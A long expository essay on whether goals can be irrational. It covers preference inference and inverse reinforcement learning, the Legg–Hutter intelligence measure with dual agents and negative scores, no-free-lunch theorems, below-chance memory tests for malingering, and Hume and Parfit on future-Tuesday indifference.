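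Together, these principles rule out the minimiser, since a woman who wants coffee has no good reason to take tea. They also count against the woman who wants to do exactly what she does, because that is hardly a sensible thing to want for its own sake. Lewis treated such principles as part of our ordinary understanding of what a person is. On that view, to interpret Karl as anti-rational is to misuse the word "want", rather than to propose an unlikely hypothesis about him. This seems to best explain why it sounds so absurd to say that the tea drinker hates tea and has failed to avoid it every day for forty years.

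But the principle of charity can support conflicting interpretations. Suppose a man smokes every day and says he wishes he didn't. If we look for desires that give him a good reason to smoke, we will conclude that he wants to smoke, but if we look for desires he ought to have, we may conclude that he wants to be healthy and can't stop. We have to weigh the two, and reasonable people will do it differently. Charity also makes it harder to judge whether someone's ends are rational, because if we interpret people as wanting sensible things wherever we can, we will seldom find anyone who wants something foolish.

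### Normative assumptions and recent results

Armstrong and Mindermann propose making assumptions openly. They use *normative assumption* to mean an assumption about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that we can't learn from observing behaviour alone. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we often agree about what others want. Lewis's principle and Veedrac's claim that people want to avoid suffering would both be examples.

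Engineers make these assumptions all the time, often without noticing. A company that wants to reduce clickbait needs to find headlines that people click on but would rather not see. Its programmers can't identify these from clicks alone, so they label examples by hand, using their own sense of what readers want.

In the usual model of noisy choice, a *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the action's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If tea is worth 1 to her, coffee is worth −1 and β is 1, she takes tea about 88% of the time. Someone for whom tea is worth −1, coffee is worth 1 and β is −1 takes tea just as often, because βR is the same for each drink. Researchers rule out the second explanation by requiring that β not be negative, which assumes that people aren't anti-rational.

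Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make this requirement in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, where they study people who are still finding out what they like. They compare it with a weaker assumption, that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Under the weaker assumption, an observer can learn which action is best for the person by guessing whatever the person did last, but they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values the other actions. Someone who settles on tea may like coffee almost as much or hate it. With Boltzmann rationality the observer can learn these values too, because the person still chooses the other drinks occasionally, and chooses the better ones more often. The observer's method also fixes the total of the rewards, since adding the same number to every reward would not change the person's choices.

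A good fit doesn't show that the Boltzmann model is true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a model of this type can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, but that the rewards it finds need not be the person's own. The noise in the model may not reflect mistakes, either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who has two aims, such as higher pay and more free time, and no fixed way to weigh them. If an experimenter forces her to choose, her answers can look like random errors even though she is fully rational.

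Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer rewards without a model of noise. They observe several imperfect people who share the same true rewards, and they need a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. They keep only the reward functions that are consistent with every limit.

Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee can't be negative and must add up to 1, and let x be the reward for tea. Someone who always takes tea falls short of the best available reward by at most 0.2. The reward for coffee, 1 − x, can then exceed x by no more than 0.2, so x is at least 0.4. Someone else always takes coffee and falls short by at most 0.1, so x is at most 0.55. Together, these limits put x between 0.4 and 0.55, even though one of the two people may be choosing the worse drink.

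Kim and colleagues prove that with enough varied people, this method can recover the right set of rewards even if none of them chooses well. But the set may include useless answers, such as equal rewards for everything, which here means x = 0.5. The method also depends on the limits, which must come from a source other than the choices. If we knew only that the tea drinker falls short by at most 1, x could be anything from 0 to 1, and tea might be the best drink for her or the worst.

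## An agent with negative intelligence and a test-taker who gets everything wrong

An observer who watches a woman drink tea has to guess what she wants. We can avoid guessing by giving an agent its goal and measuring how well it does. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure of intelligence along these lines in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure has a minimum score of zero, but a later version allows negative scores. In that version, an agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets exactly the opposite score.

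### Intelligence as average reward

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *environment* is anything the agent can interact with, such as a game or a puzzle. At each turn the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent can learn from them without understanding language. A dog, for example, can learn a trick by being given treats.

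In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins $1 for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't have to decide how much less a late reward should count than an early one. The agent's intelligence is then

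Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every such environment that a computer can simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents expect simple patterns. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth.

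By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very little intelligence because it can only play chess. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, describes the measure as a theoretical definition that can't be used directly to evaluate real agents.

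Rewards in the original measure run from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter say that a random agent has the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". An agent that does try to perform badly, by working out which action brings the most reward and then avoiding it, could score below the random one, but its score would not show that it was good at avoiding rewards.

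### Dual agents and dual environments

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to environments that can punish agents as well as reward them. Rewards now range from −1 to 1, and negative rewards are punishments. The paper excludes environments in which the total reward never settles on a value, such as one that gives rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on forever.

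Every agent π has a *dual agent*, written π̄, which acts as π would if rewards and punishments were swapped. If s is everything that has happened so far, and s̄ is the same history with the sign of every reward changed, then the probability that the dual takes action a is

π̄(a | s) = π(a | s̄).

If an agent is good at finding rewards, its dual is good at finding punishments, much like an anti-rational planner. Similarly, a *dual environment* behaves like the original environment except that all its rewards have the opposite sign.

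Suppose an agent has three turns on a machine with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 0.2 and the other gives −0.2, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It tries left, then right, and then repeats whichever was better. The first two rewards cancel out and the third is 0.2, so the total is 0.2 whichever button is good. Its dual also tries both buttons, but then repeats the worse one and ends with −0.2.

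That agent wastes a turn, because one press is enough to tell which button is good. A better agent presses the left button first, keeps pressing it if it is good, and switches if it isn't. The table compares these agents and their duals with one that always presses left.

| Agent | Total if left is good | Total if right is good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both, repeats the better | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
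| Its dual: tries both, repeats the worse | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stays if the first press pays, otherwise switches | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Its dual: stays if the first press costs, otherwise switches | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Always left | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The environment where right is good is the dual of the one where left is good. Alexander and Hutter's Theorem 5 states that reversing both the agent and the environment reverses the total:

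V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ).

In the table, the agent that stays or switches earns 0.6 when left is good, so its dual earns −0.6 when right is good. The theorem is true because every sequence of presses and rewards has a mirror image with the same presses and opposite rewards. The dual agent in the dual environment produces each mirror image as often as the original agent in the original environment produces the corresponding sequence.

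Reversing only the agent doesn't always reverse the total. When left is good, the agent that stays or switches earns 0.6, but its dual loses only 0.2. The dual had to press a button to find out which was bad, and it happened to press the good one first.

Subtracting 1 from every reward would also turn rewards into punishments. But, as with utilities, this shift wouldn't change the choices of an agent that knew exactly how its environment worked. Alexander and Hutter note one exception, for agents that can leave. For example, players should stay at a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should leave if every payout drops by a dollar.

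### Giving blind luck a score of zero

The averages in the table weight the two environments equally. In the Legg–Hutter measure, the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, called the *reference machine*. Suppose the program for "left is good" is one bit shorter than the program for "right is good", so "left is good" gets twice the weight. The agent that always presses left now averages (2 × 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = 0.2. It never learns anything, but it scores as well as the agent that tries both buttons.

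Alexander and Hutter avoid this by using a symmetric reference machine, on which every environment is exactly as complex as its dual. To build one, they take an ordinary programming language and require every program to begin with the word POS or NEG. A program that begins with POS runs as usual, while NEG reverses the sign of every reward. The programs for an environment and its dual then differ only in their first word. They argue that using positive numbers for rewards is only a convention, so a program should have to declare which convention it uses.

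On a symmetric machine, an agent's dual always has minus the agent's score:

Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π).

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. For example, an agent that always presses left loses in the dual environment whatever it gains by luck in the original.

A symmetric machine doesn't remove every bias. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it half the possible weight and gives almost none to all the others together. An agent's score would then be roughly half its value in that one environment. A symmetric machine could likewise give nearly all the weight to one environment and its dual. Alexander and Hutter are less concerned about this freedom to choose the machine, and suggest using it to measure particular abilities, such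 as chess intelligence, with a machine on which chess is easy to program.

Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that a reasonable measure of intelligence should be symmetric even if it isn't Legg and Hutter's. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each environment, then acts as π on heads and as π's dual on tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual but makes no real difference, so both versions should have the same score. They think it natural that an agent with a nonzero score should never tie with its dual. If so, the coin-tossing agent must score 0. Its score should also be the average of the scores of π and its dual, so one of those scores must be the negative of the other.

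Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) made this argument rigorous in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*. An agent in this theory is only a function from histories to probabilities of actions, so it can't toss a coin and remember how it landed. But they showed how to define such an agent with the same expected reward as the coin-tosser. This agent behaves as if it knew that either π or the dual was choosing its actions, but not which, and updated its guess after each action.

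This mixture is *self-dual*, meaning it would act the same if rewards and punishments were swapped. Alexander and colleagues' Theorem 26 applies to any measure that sums an agent's expected rewards with nonnegative weights. On such a measure, all self-dual agents score 0 exactly when every agent's dual has the negative of that agent's score. If all self-dual agents score 0, then so does the mixture of π and its dual, so ½Υ(π) + ½Υ(π̄) = 0 and the two scores are opposite. Conversely, if every dual has the negative of its agent's score, then a self-dual agent's score equals its own negative and must be 0.

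The theorem is useful because the condition about self-dual agents looks weaker and easier to accept. It seems obvious that an agent that ignores rewards should score 0, but some self-dual agents do respond to rewards. For example, an agent might stop pressing any button that does nothing and keep pressing any button that gives a reward or a penalty. That agent reacts to the size of a reward and ignores its sign. It has learned something about its environment, so it is less obvious that it should score the same as an agent that learns nothing.

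### Whether to ignore the sign of the score

An agent with a score of −0.4 performs badly, but it has to learn as much about the buttons as an agent that scores 0.4. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider using the absolute value, |Υ(π)|, as a measure of intelligence. They write that if functions could have desires, we might give the agent the benefit of the doubt and assume that it wants punishment. They connect this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

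An agent with negative intelligence has been compared to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true–false intelligence test. Getting every answer wrong is as hard as getting every answer right. On a test of 100 questions, someone who guessed would achieve each result about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

Alexander and Hutter regard the two scores as equally valid. The signed score measures performance, and the absolute score measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards to an extreme, whether high or low. This seems right, as long as "consistently" means in the same direction across environments. Suppose an agent can tell chess-like environments from the rest, and it seeks rewards in the first kind and punishments in the second, with equally great skill. If the two kinds carry about the same weight, its gains and losses nearly cancel, and its absolute score is close to 0, like that of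 an agent that always presses left.

Taking the absolute value within each environment before averaging would credit that agent's skill but also reward luck. The agent that always presses left gets 0.6 or −0.6, so it would score 0.6, the highest in the table. The absolute score therefore works well for an agent with a single sign error and badly for one that is reversed only in places, like the half-reversed game program.

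An owner who knew that an agent's score was negative could change the sign of all its rewards, making it behave like its dual, which has a positive score. But the owner would first have to find out the sign of the agent's score, and Alexander and Hutter show that on at least one symmetric machine no program can determine this for every agent.

Their proof uses an environment that first gives the agent a reward of 0.01 and then waits for it to submit a computer program. If the agent submits one, the environment takes away 0.51 and runs the program. If the program ever finishes, the environment gives a reward of 1. The agent's total is 0.5 if the program finishes and −0.5 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program will finish.

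The reference machine gives nearly all the weight to this environment and its dual. If an agent submitted the same program in both, its totals would cancel. But the dual starts with −0.01 instead of 0.01, so an agent can recognise it and submit nothing there, losing only 0.01. The sign of the agent's overall score then depends on whether the program finishes.

Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine. If the machine needn't be symmetric, the problem can be trivial, because one environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 could have enough weight to make all scores positive. The proof uses agents designed to make the sign hard to find, so the result doesn't mean that signs are usually hard to find in practice. Someone who bought the investment program could find its sign by watching it make a few choices, if they knew the numbers were profits.

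### Hill-climbing and hill-descending

In the button example, seeking reward scores better than seeking punishment. Well-known results in search theory seem to imply that there is no such difference. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective function.

A *hill-climbing* algorithm looks at the points near its current position, moves to the highest, and repeats. A *hill-descending* algorithm does the same but moves to the lowest. Wolpert and Macready say that hill-climbing is no better than hill-descending at finding high ground if we average over all possible landscapes, although we would expect it to be.

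Suppose four points lie in a row from west to east, and each is 10, 20 or 30 metres high. Two algorithms, a climber and a descender, have both checked the middle two points. The western one is 10 metres high and the eastern one is 20. The goal of each algorithm is to find a 30-metre point on its next check. The climber checks the far east point, next to the 20, and the descender checks the far west point, next to the 10.

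The two unseen points have nine possible combinations of heights. In two, only the east point is 30 metres high and the climber wins. In another two, only the west point is that high and the descender wins. In the other five they tie, because both points are 30 metres high or neither is. If all nine are equally likely, the upward slope to the east doesn't help predict the height of either unseen point.

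The theorem covers algorithms that learn about a function only by checking its value at particular points. It applies when there are finitely many points and possible values, and it doesn't count repeat checks of the same point. It doesn't cover methods that evaluate partial solutions, such as a program that drops a partial route because no extension would make it long enough.

The buttons illustrate the same idea if what each one pays can change from turn to turn. Over three turns the two buttons make six payments, each 0.2 or −0.2, so there are 64 possible schedules. If all 64 are equally likely, a button that has just paid 0.2 is no more likely to pay 0.2 again, and all five agents in the table average 0. Each dual's score is still minus its original's, but both are now 0.

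Hibbard proved a similar result for intelligence measures. He considered environments with finitely many states in which no state occurs twice, and gave the same weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. He argued that useful measures therefore need weights under which agents can predict the future from the past. He also questioned whether simpler environments should get more weight, because an environment is more like a question than an answer, and longer programs are harder questions.

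Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, insists that the equal weights are a mathematical tool and not a claim about the real world. In his view, the theorems show that nobody can justify preferring one algorithm to another without an assumption about which problems it will meet. An algorithm does well when it suits the problems that are likely to come up. For example, the climber does well if the ground beyond a slope continues to rise nine times out of ten, and the descender does well if it falls away that often.

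Wolpert compares two ways for scientists to choose between prediction methods. In *cross-validation*, a researcher holds back some of the data, tests several methods on it, and uses the one that does best. *Anti-cross-validation* is the same, except that the researcher uses the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible relationships in the data, the two procedures do equally well on new cases. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and says that it is hard to construct cases where it does better. But he also says that nobody has stated mathematically what we must assume about the world to justify cross-validation.

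Some environments punish sensible learning. *Universal Intelligence* describes a man who puts twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the answer is yes and keeps it if the answer is no. At the thirteenth note, any intelligent person would say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A person too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even though that choice sometimes fails.

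The no-free-lunch theorems probably don't apply to real problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions. The set must be *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling any function's values among the points produces another function in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, if we shuffled the heights on a map of the Alps, the result would look nothing like a mountain range.

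Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied what happens if simple functions are more likely, using the same kind of weights as the Legg–Hutter measure. Some algorithms then do better than others, but the advantage is smaller than one might hope because some simple functions are very hard to search. One example is a flat plain with a single peak. Describing it takes little more than the peak's position, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 points, but looking at the plain gives no clue to where the peak is. If there are 99 points and the peak is equally likely to be at any of them, every algorithm needs 50 looks on average.

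Everitt and colleagues prove that under these weights, the average number of looks needed to find the highest point grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the algorithm. They warn against overstating this result, because the constant of proportionality could be tiny and could differ greatly between algorithms.

Rejecting equal weights doesn't by itself favour the climber. Wolpert points out that unequal weights could just as well favour the descender, and that the algorithms tie again if we average over all possible ways of weighting the functions. So even when we know that the objective is to find high ground, we can't say whether climbing is a good procedure until we know something about the ground. A view that treats rationality as a fit between procedure and objective must therefore also include the world, or at least the agent's beliefs about it. Expected utility theory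 already does this by giving the agent probabilities.

### Plato on getting things wrong on purpose

Alexander and Hutter support their example of a test-taker who gets everything wrong with a quotation from Plato's *Lesser Hippias*. In this dialogue, Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts of his knowledge. They begin with Homer's heroes, and Hippias thinks Achilles is better than Odysseus because Achilles is truthful and Odysseus is a liar.

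Socrates asks who would be best at lying about arithmetic. If someone asks Hippias for three times seven hundred, he can give a wrong answer whenever he likes, because he knows the right one. An ignorant person who tried to lie might tell the truth by accident. So the expert is best at both telling the truth and lying, and the truthful person and the liar can't be opposites.

Socrates then extends the argument to other abilities. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't run any faster. The same goes for a wrestler who falls on purpose and a singer who sings out of tune on purpose. It even applies to parts of the body, since we would rather have feet that limp when we choose than feet that always limp.

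Finally, Socrates applies the argument to justice. He says justice must be a kind of power or knowledge of the soul, or both. The more powerful and knowledgeable soul is better, and it is also the one that can do wrong on purpose. So the person who does wrong on purpose, if there is such a person, must be good. Hippias says he can't agree, and Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either. Many readers think the words "if there is such a person" let Socrates avoid the conclusion, because in other dialogues he argues that nobody does wrong willingly.

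The argument works well for the runner, because speed is an ability and running slowly on purpose doesn't reduce it. But it depends on the runner being able to run fast if he chooses. The dual agent has no such choice, because it seeks punishment in every environment. It does well only if someone else changes the signs of its rewards. The comparison therefore shows that the dual has an ability, but one it never uses to get a reward.

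Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that in a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident, but that the reverse is true of *practical wisdom*, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. A carpenter who cuts a board too short as a joke is still a good carpenter, whereas someone who knowingly ruins his own life for no reason shows a lack of practical wisdom.

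A craft can serve opposite ends. A doctor's knowledge of drugs, for example, would also make her an expert poisoner. Practical wisdom, as Aristotle understands it, differs from a craft because it includes having good ends. It also requires the ability to achieve whatever end one has, for which he uses a different word, usually translated as *cleverness*. He considers cleverness admirable when the end is good and mere villainy when it is bad.

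In the *Metaphysics* Aristotle also objects to the example of limping. Someone who limps on purpose is only imitating a limp, and someone who really made himself lame on purpose would presumably be worse off than a person lame by accident. This is a good objection to treating every deliberate failure as a display of skill. The investment program with the minus sign really loses its owner's money rather than imitating a loss.

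The absolute score roughly measures cleverness, since it is high when the agent reaches an extreme, whether or not that extreme is worth reaching. The signed score comes closer to measuring practical wisdom because it also depends on direction, though it treats the reward as the good and doesn't measure whether the reward is worth having. But the distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom doesn't settle which of them we should call rationality. A defender of the procedure view could accept everything Aristotle says about wisdom and still hold that rationality is just cleverness.

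Aristotle also argues that bad character distorts a person's view of what is worth doing. If so, a person can't have bad ends while seeing everything else clearly. This may well be true of many people, since cruel or greedy people often have a false picture of others. The argument is harder to apply to a program that keeps its objective separate from the rest of its code, because changing the objective's sign leaves the program's predictions as accurate as before.

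### Scores below chance

Psychologists use the idea behind the all-wrong test to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory, perhaps to win compensation after an accident or to avoid a criminal trial. In a *forced-choice test*, an examiner shows the person a series of pictures and later presents each one beside a new picture, asking which of the two they saw before. The person has to pick one even if they say they can't remember.

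Someone with no memory of the pictures can only guess, and should get about half right. Someone who remembers them and wants to seem forgetful may pick too many wrong answers. The table shows the probability of getting a low score by guessing on 100 questions.

| Number right out of 100 | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|
| 45 or fewer | 0.18 |
| 40 or fewer | 0.03 |
| 35 or fewer | 0.002 |
| 30 or fewer | 0.00004 |

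A score of 45 is unremarkable, but a score of 35 is strong evidence that the person recognised at least some of the pictures. It isn't proof, because about 18 in every 10,000 people with no memory of the pictures would score 35 or lower by chance.

The distance from 50 works like the absolute score, and it has the same weakness. A low score tells us roughly the least that someone must remember, but they may remember far more. An honest person who remembered 30 of the pictures and guessed the other 70 would expect to get 65 right, which is 15 above chance. A score of 35 is just as far below chance, but a person who remembered every picture could also get it by answering 65 questions wrongly on purpose.

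A low score does not show why the answers are wrong. A person with a perfect memory and no wish to deceive anyone would score close to 0 if they misheard the instructions and picked the new picture each time. The same would happen if the examiner marked correct answers with the key upside down. Both are sign errors, like a minus sign typed by accident, and the examiner can look for them by explaining the task again or checking the key. If the examiner rules them out, it becomes much more plausible that the person meant to fail.

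Deliberately failing a test like this is often a poor way to deceive the examiner. A person who wants to seem forgetful needs to score about 50, as a forgetful person would, rather than 0. Someone who remembers every picture and deliberately gets every answer wrong will score 0, which reveals that they remember the pictures. A shrewder person could ignore the pictures and toss a coin for each answer, and the examiner couldn't tell that score from honest guessing.

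## Preferences that seem irrational in themselves

Someone who fails a memory test on purpose usually wants something ordinary, such as compensation. Once we know this, the wrong answers look like a sensible way to get it, and any remaining objection is moral. Cases where the aim itself seems pointless are harder to judge. A person might plan carefully and calculate without error in order to bring about their own agony. If that person is irrational, the fault must lie in the objective, because nothing is wrong with the procedure.

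### Hume and the scratched finger

Hume denied that an objective can be irrational in itself in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is the lesser good. He wasn't recommending such preferences, but he thought that whatever is wrong with them isn't a failure of reasoning.

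Hume thought we use reason only to work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover causes and effects from experience. Neither moves anyone to act unless they already want something. A merchant, for example, adds up what he owes only because he wants to pay it. Hume argued that since reason alone can't move anyone to act, it can't stop anyone from acting either. He therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", using "passions" for both desires and emotions.

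Hume also argued that a passion can't be false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way. He thought that being angry, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing. This argument is weaker, since people are normally angry with someone about something.

Hume allowed two senses in which a passion can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, like fear of a burglar when the noise is only the cat. Or the person may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that won't achieve the end. In both cases, he said, the judgement is unreasonable and not the passion. In his example, a person who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent will stop wanting it once convinced that it doesn't.

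Hume thought that reason often seems to conflict with desire because some desires, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that we barely feel them and mistake them for reason. On this account, a reader who finds it irrational to prefer the end of the world to a scratch has noticed that the preference conflicts with their own calm desires.

### Agony on a Tuesday

The best-known counterexample to Hume comes from *The Best Objection to the Self-Interest Theory*, a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It describes a man who cares greatly about his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He doesn't care at all about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays, though when a Tuesday arrives he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder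 one on Wednesday.

The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels the pain, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. So he has neither of the faults Hume recognised.

The man's preferences also satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose it is Monday and we rate pain from 0 to 10. An ordinary person's utility is minus the total pain to come, and his is minus the total pain to come on days other than Tuesday.

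| Prospect | Pain on Tuesday | Pain on Wednesday | Ordinary person's utility | The man's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agony on Tuesday | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Mild pain on Wednesday | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A coin toss on Wednesday | 0 | 0 or 6 | −3 | −3 |

The man thinks agony on Tuesday is as good as no operation, and better than mild pain on Wednesday. He can still satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because anyone who ranks lotteries by the average of a fixed utility function does, whatever the function is. Each prospect has a number, so he can compare any two, and his preferences can't form a cycle. If we mix each of two prospects half and half with the same third one, the gap between them halves, but the higher one stays higher. Continuity holds too, because for any value between those of a better and a worse prospect, some mixture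 of the two has that value.

A money pump looks more promising, because his preferences change at midnight, but it works only if he doesn't foresee the change. Suppose the mild operation is booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay a dollar to have the agonising one on Tuesday instead. When Tuesday comes, he cares about Tuesday's pain and pays another dollar to switch back, which leaves him with the original booking and two dollars less. If he knows on Monday that he will switch back, he has no reason to pay the first dollar. The axioms also apply to preferences at a single time, so they don't forbid people to change their minds, as some do when they pay for a tattoo and later pay to remove it.

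### Parfit's argument

Parfit thinks the man is still irrational. If the man has to choose between agony on Tuesday and mild pain on Wednesday, the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday gives him no reason to prefer it. He has no other reason, and it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

Parfit replies to Hume that reasoning concerns actions as well as beliefs, because there are also reasons for acting. A desire can't be false, but it can fail to give its owner any reason to act on it. Parfit (2001) later held that facts provide reasons when they count in favour of a belief, a desire or an act. For example, the fact that calling an ambulance might save a life counts in favour of calling one. On this view, the problem with the Tuesday man's preference is that the name of the day doesn't count in favour of anything.

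Parfit accepts odd tastes. He says that people who love cold showers and people who hate them are equally rational, as are the many people who can't bear squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon, and calls it an excellent whim. Even a preference for the worse of two pains can be defended if the person wants to do penance or become tougher, but the Tuesday man has no such defence.

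Two more imaginary people illustrate what Parfit thinks has gone wrong. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because half of three is less than two. The other is very generous to people who live within a mile of his home and does nothing for flood victims a quarter of a mile further out. Many people care more about the near future and about their own community, but these two draw the line arbitrarily. It is hard to see why pain should matter half as much because it comes in 53 weeks rather than 52.

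Part of the dispute with Hume is about the word "irrational", which Parfit uses for any desire that is open to rational criticism. He admits that this is broader than the usual meaning. A Humean who agreed that the man has no good reason to choose agony, but wouldn't call him irrational, would hardly be disagreeing with Parfit. The real disagreement is with Humeans who think the man does have a reason, because he prefers agony on Tuesday.

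Some people sympathetic to Hume accept a compromise that Parfit calls the Deliberative Theory, on which what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we knew the facts and thought clearly. Its defenders could say that nobody who thought clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit answers that this could be either true by definition or a prediction. If "thinking clearly" is defined to exclude such desires, whoever wrote the definition has already decided which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction, nobody knows whether it is true, and a theory of rationality should still apply to a clear-thinking person who had the desire. The Deliberative Theory implies that if Hume's preference survived clear thinking, its owner would be rational to set off a doomsday machine to avoid a scratch.

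The blog post *Examples of irrational desires* (2007) argues instead that the preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike. A more coherent set of desires, it says, would value future Tuesdays like any other day. This argument is appealing because most Humeans accept that desires should be coherent. But pain on Tuesday and pain on Wednesday are like cases only if the day doesn't matter, and to this man it does. The argument therefore has to assume that the day is irrelevant, which brings back Parfit's claim about reasons.

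### Street's coherent eccentric

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to Parfit that the man seems much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critic's blog post, summarises her argument that Parfit describes a man in conflict with himself, who arranges on Monday for his Tuesday self to suffer and tries on Tuesday to undo the arrangement. On her view, this conflict, rather than the indifference, may be what disturbs us.

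Street therefore considers a man called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of burning coals. He still feels the pain, but it doesn't upset him, and he sees no need to avoid it beforehand or regret it afterwards, so it is rather sensible for him to have an operation on a Tuesday. Indy is very strange, but it is difficult to say what mistake he is making.

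The critic objects that Indy isn't the man we were asked to judge, because his preference depends on how the pain feels and not on what day it is. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. To test whether the day itself matters to him, the critic offers him a choice. A machine will give him either moderate suffering on Wednesday or the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and just hadn't experienced any. If he picks Tuesday, he can no longer defend his preference by pointing to his detachment.

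This works well as an objection to Indy, but it doesn't identify a mistake made by someone who picks Tuesday. The post says only that such a person intuitively seems as irrational as ever. Hume's calm desires could explain the intuition. Nearly everyone has a steady wish to avoid their own future suffering, and it is hard to imagine lacking it. The man who picks Tuesday breaks no rule that he accepts, and he won't regret his choice when he learns afterwards what day it was. Parfit would say that he ought to regret it. It's hard to see how more detail about the man could settle this, because Hume and Parfit disagree about whether there are reasons that don't depend on what anyone cares about.

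The man's aim is at least intelligible. Like most people, he wants less pain, except that he does not care about pain on one day of the week. We can easily predict his choices. If something is wrong with him, it is that his aim is irrational, not that he lacks one.

### Someone who wants to be in pain

Parfit also describes a person who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time. Actual masochists have complicated motives, but this person knows that he will intensely dislike the pain and that it won't relieve any guilt or benefit him in any other way. Parfit expects most of us to call this desire irrational, because what the person wants is worth avoiding.

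This person's utility function is the ordinary hedonist's with the sign reversed. The ordinary person's utility for the Tuesday agony was −9 and his is 9, and reversing a utility function doesn't violate any of the axioms. He treats all his pains alike and draws no arbitrary lines between them, so the only objection left is that pain is a bad thing to want. In one way, this makes him a better test of Hume's view than the Tuesday man.

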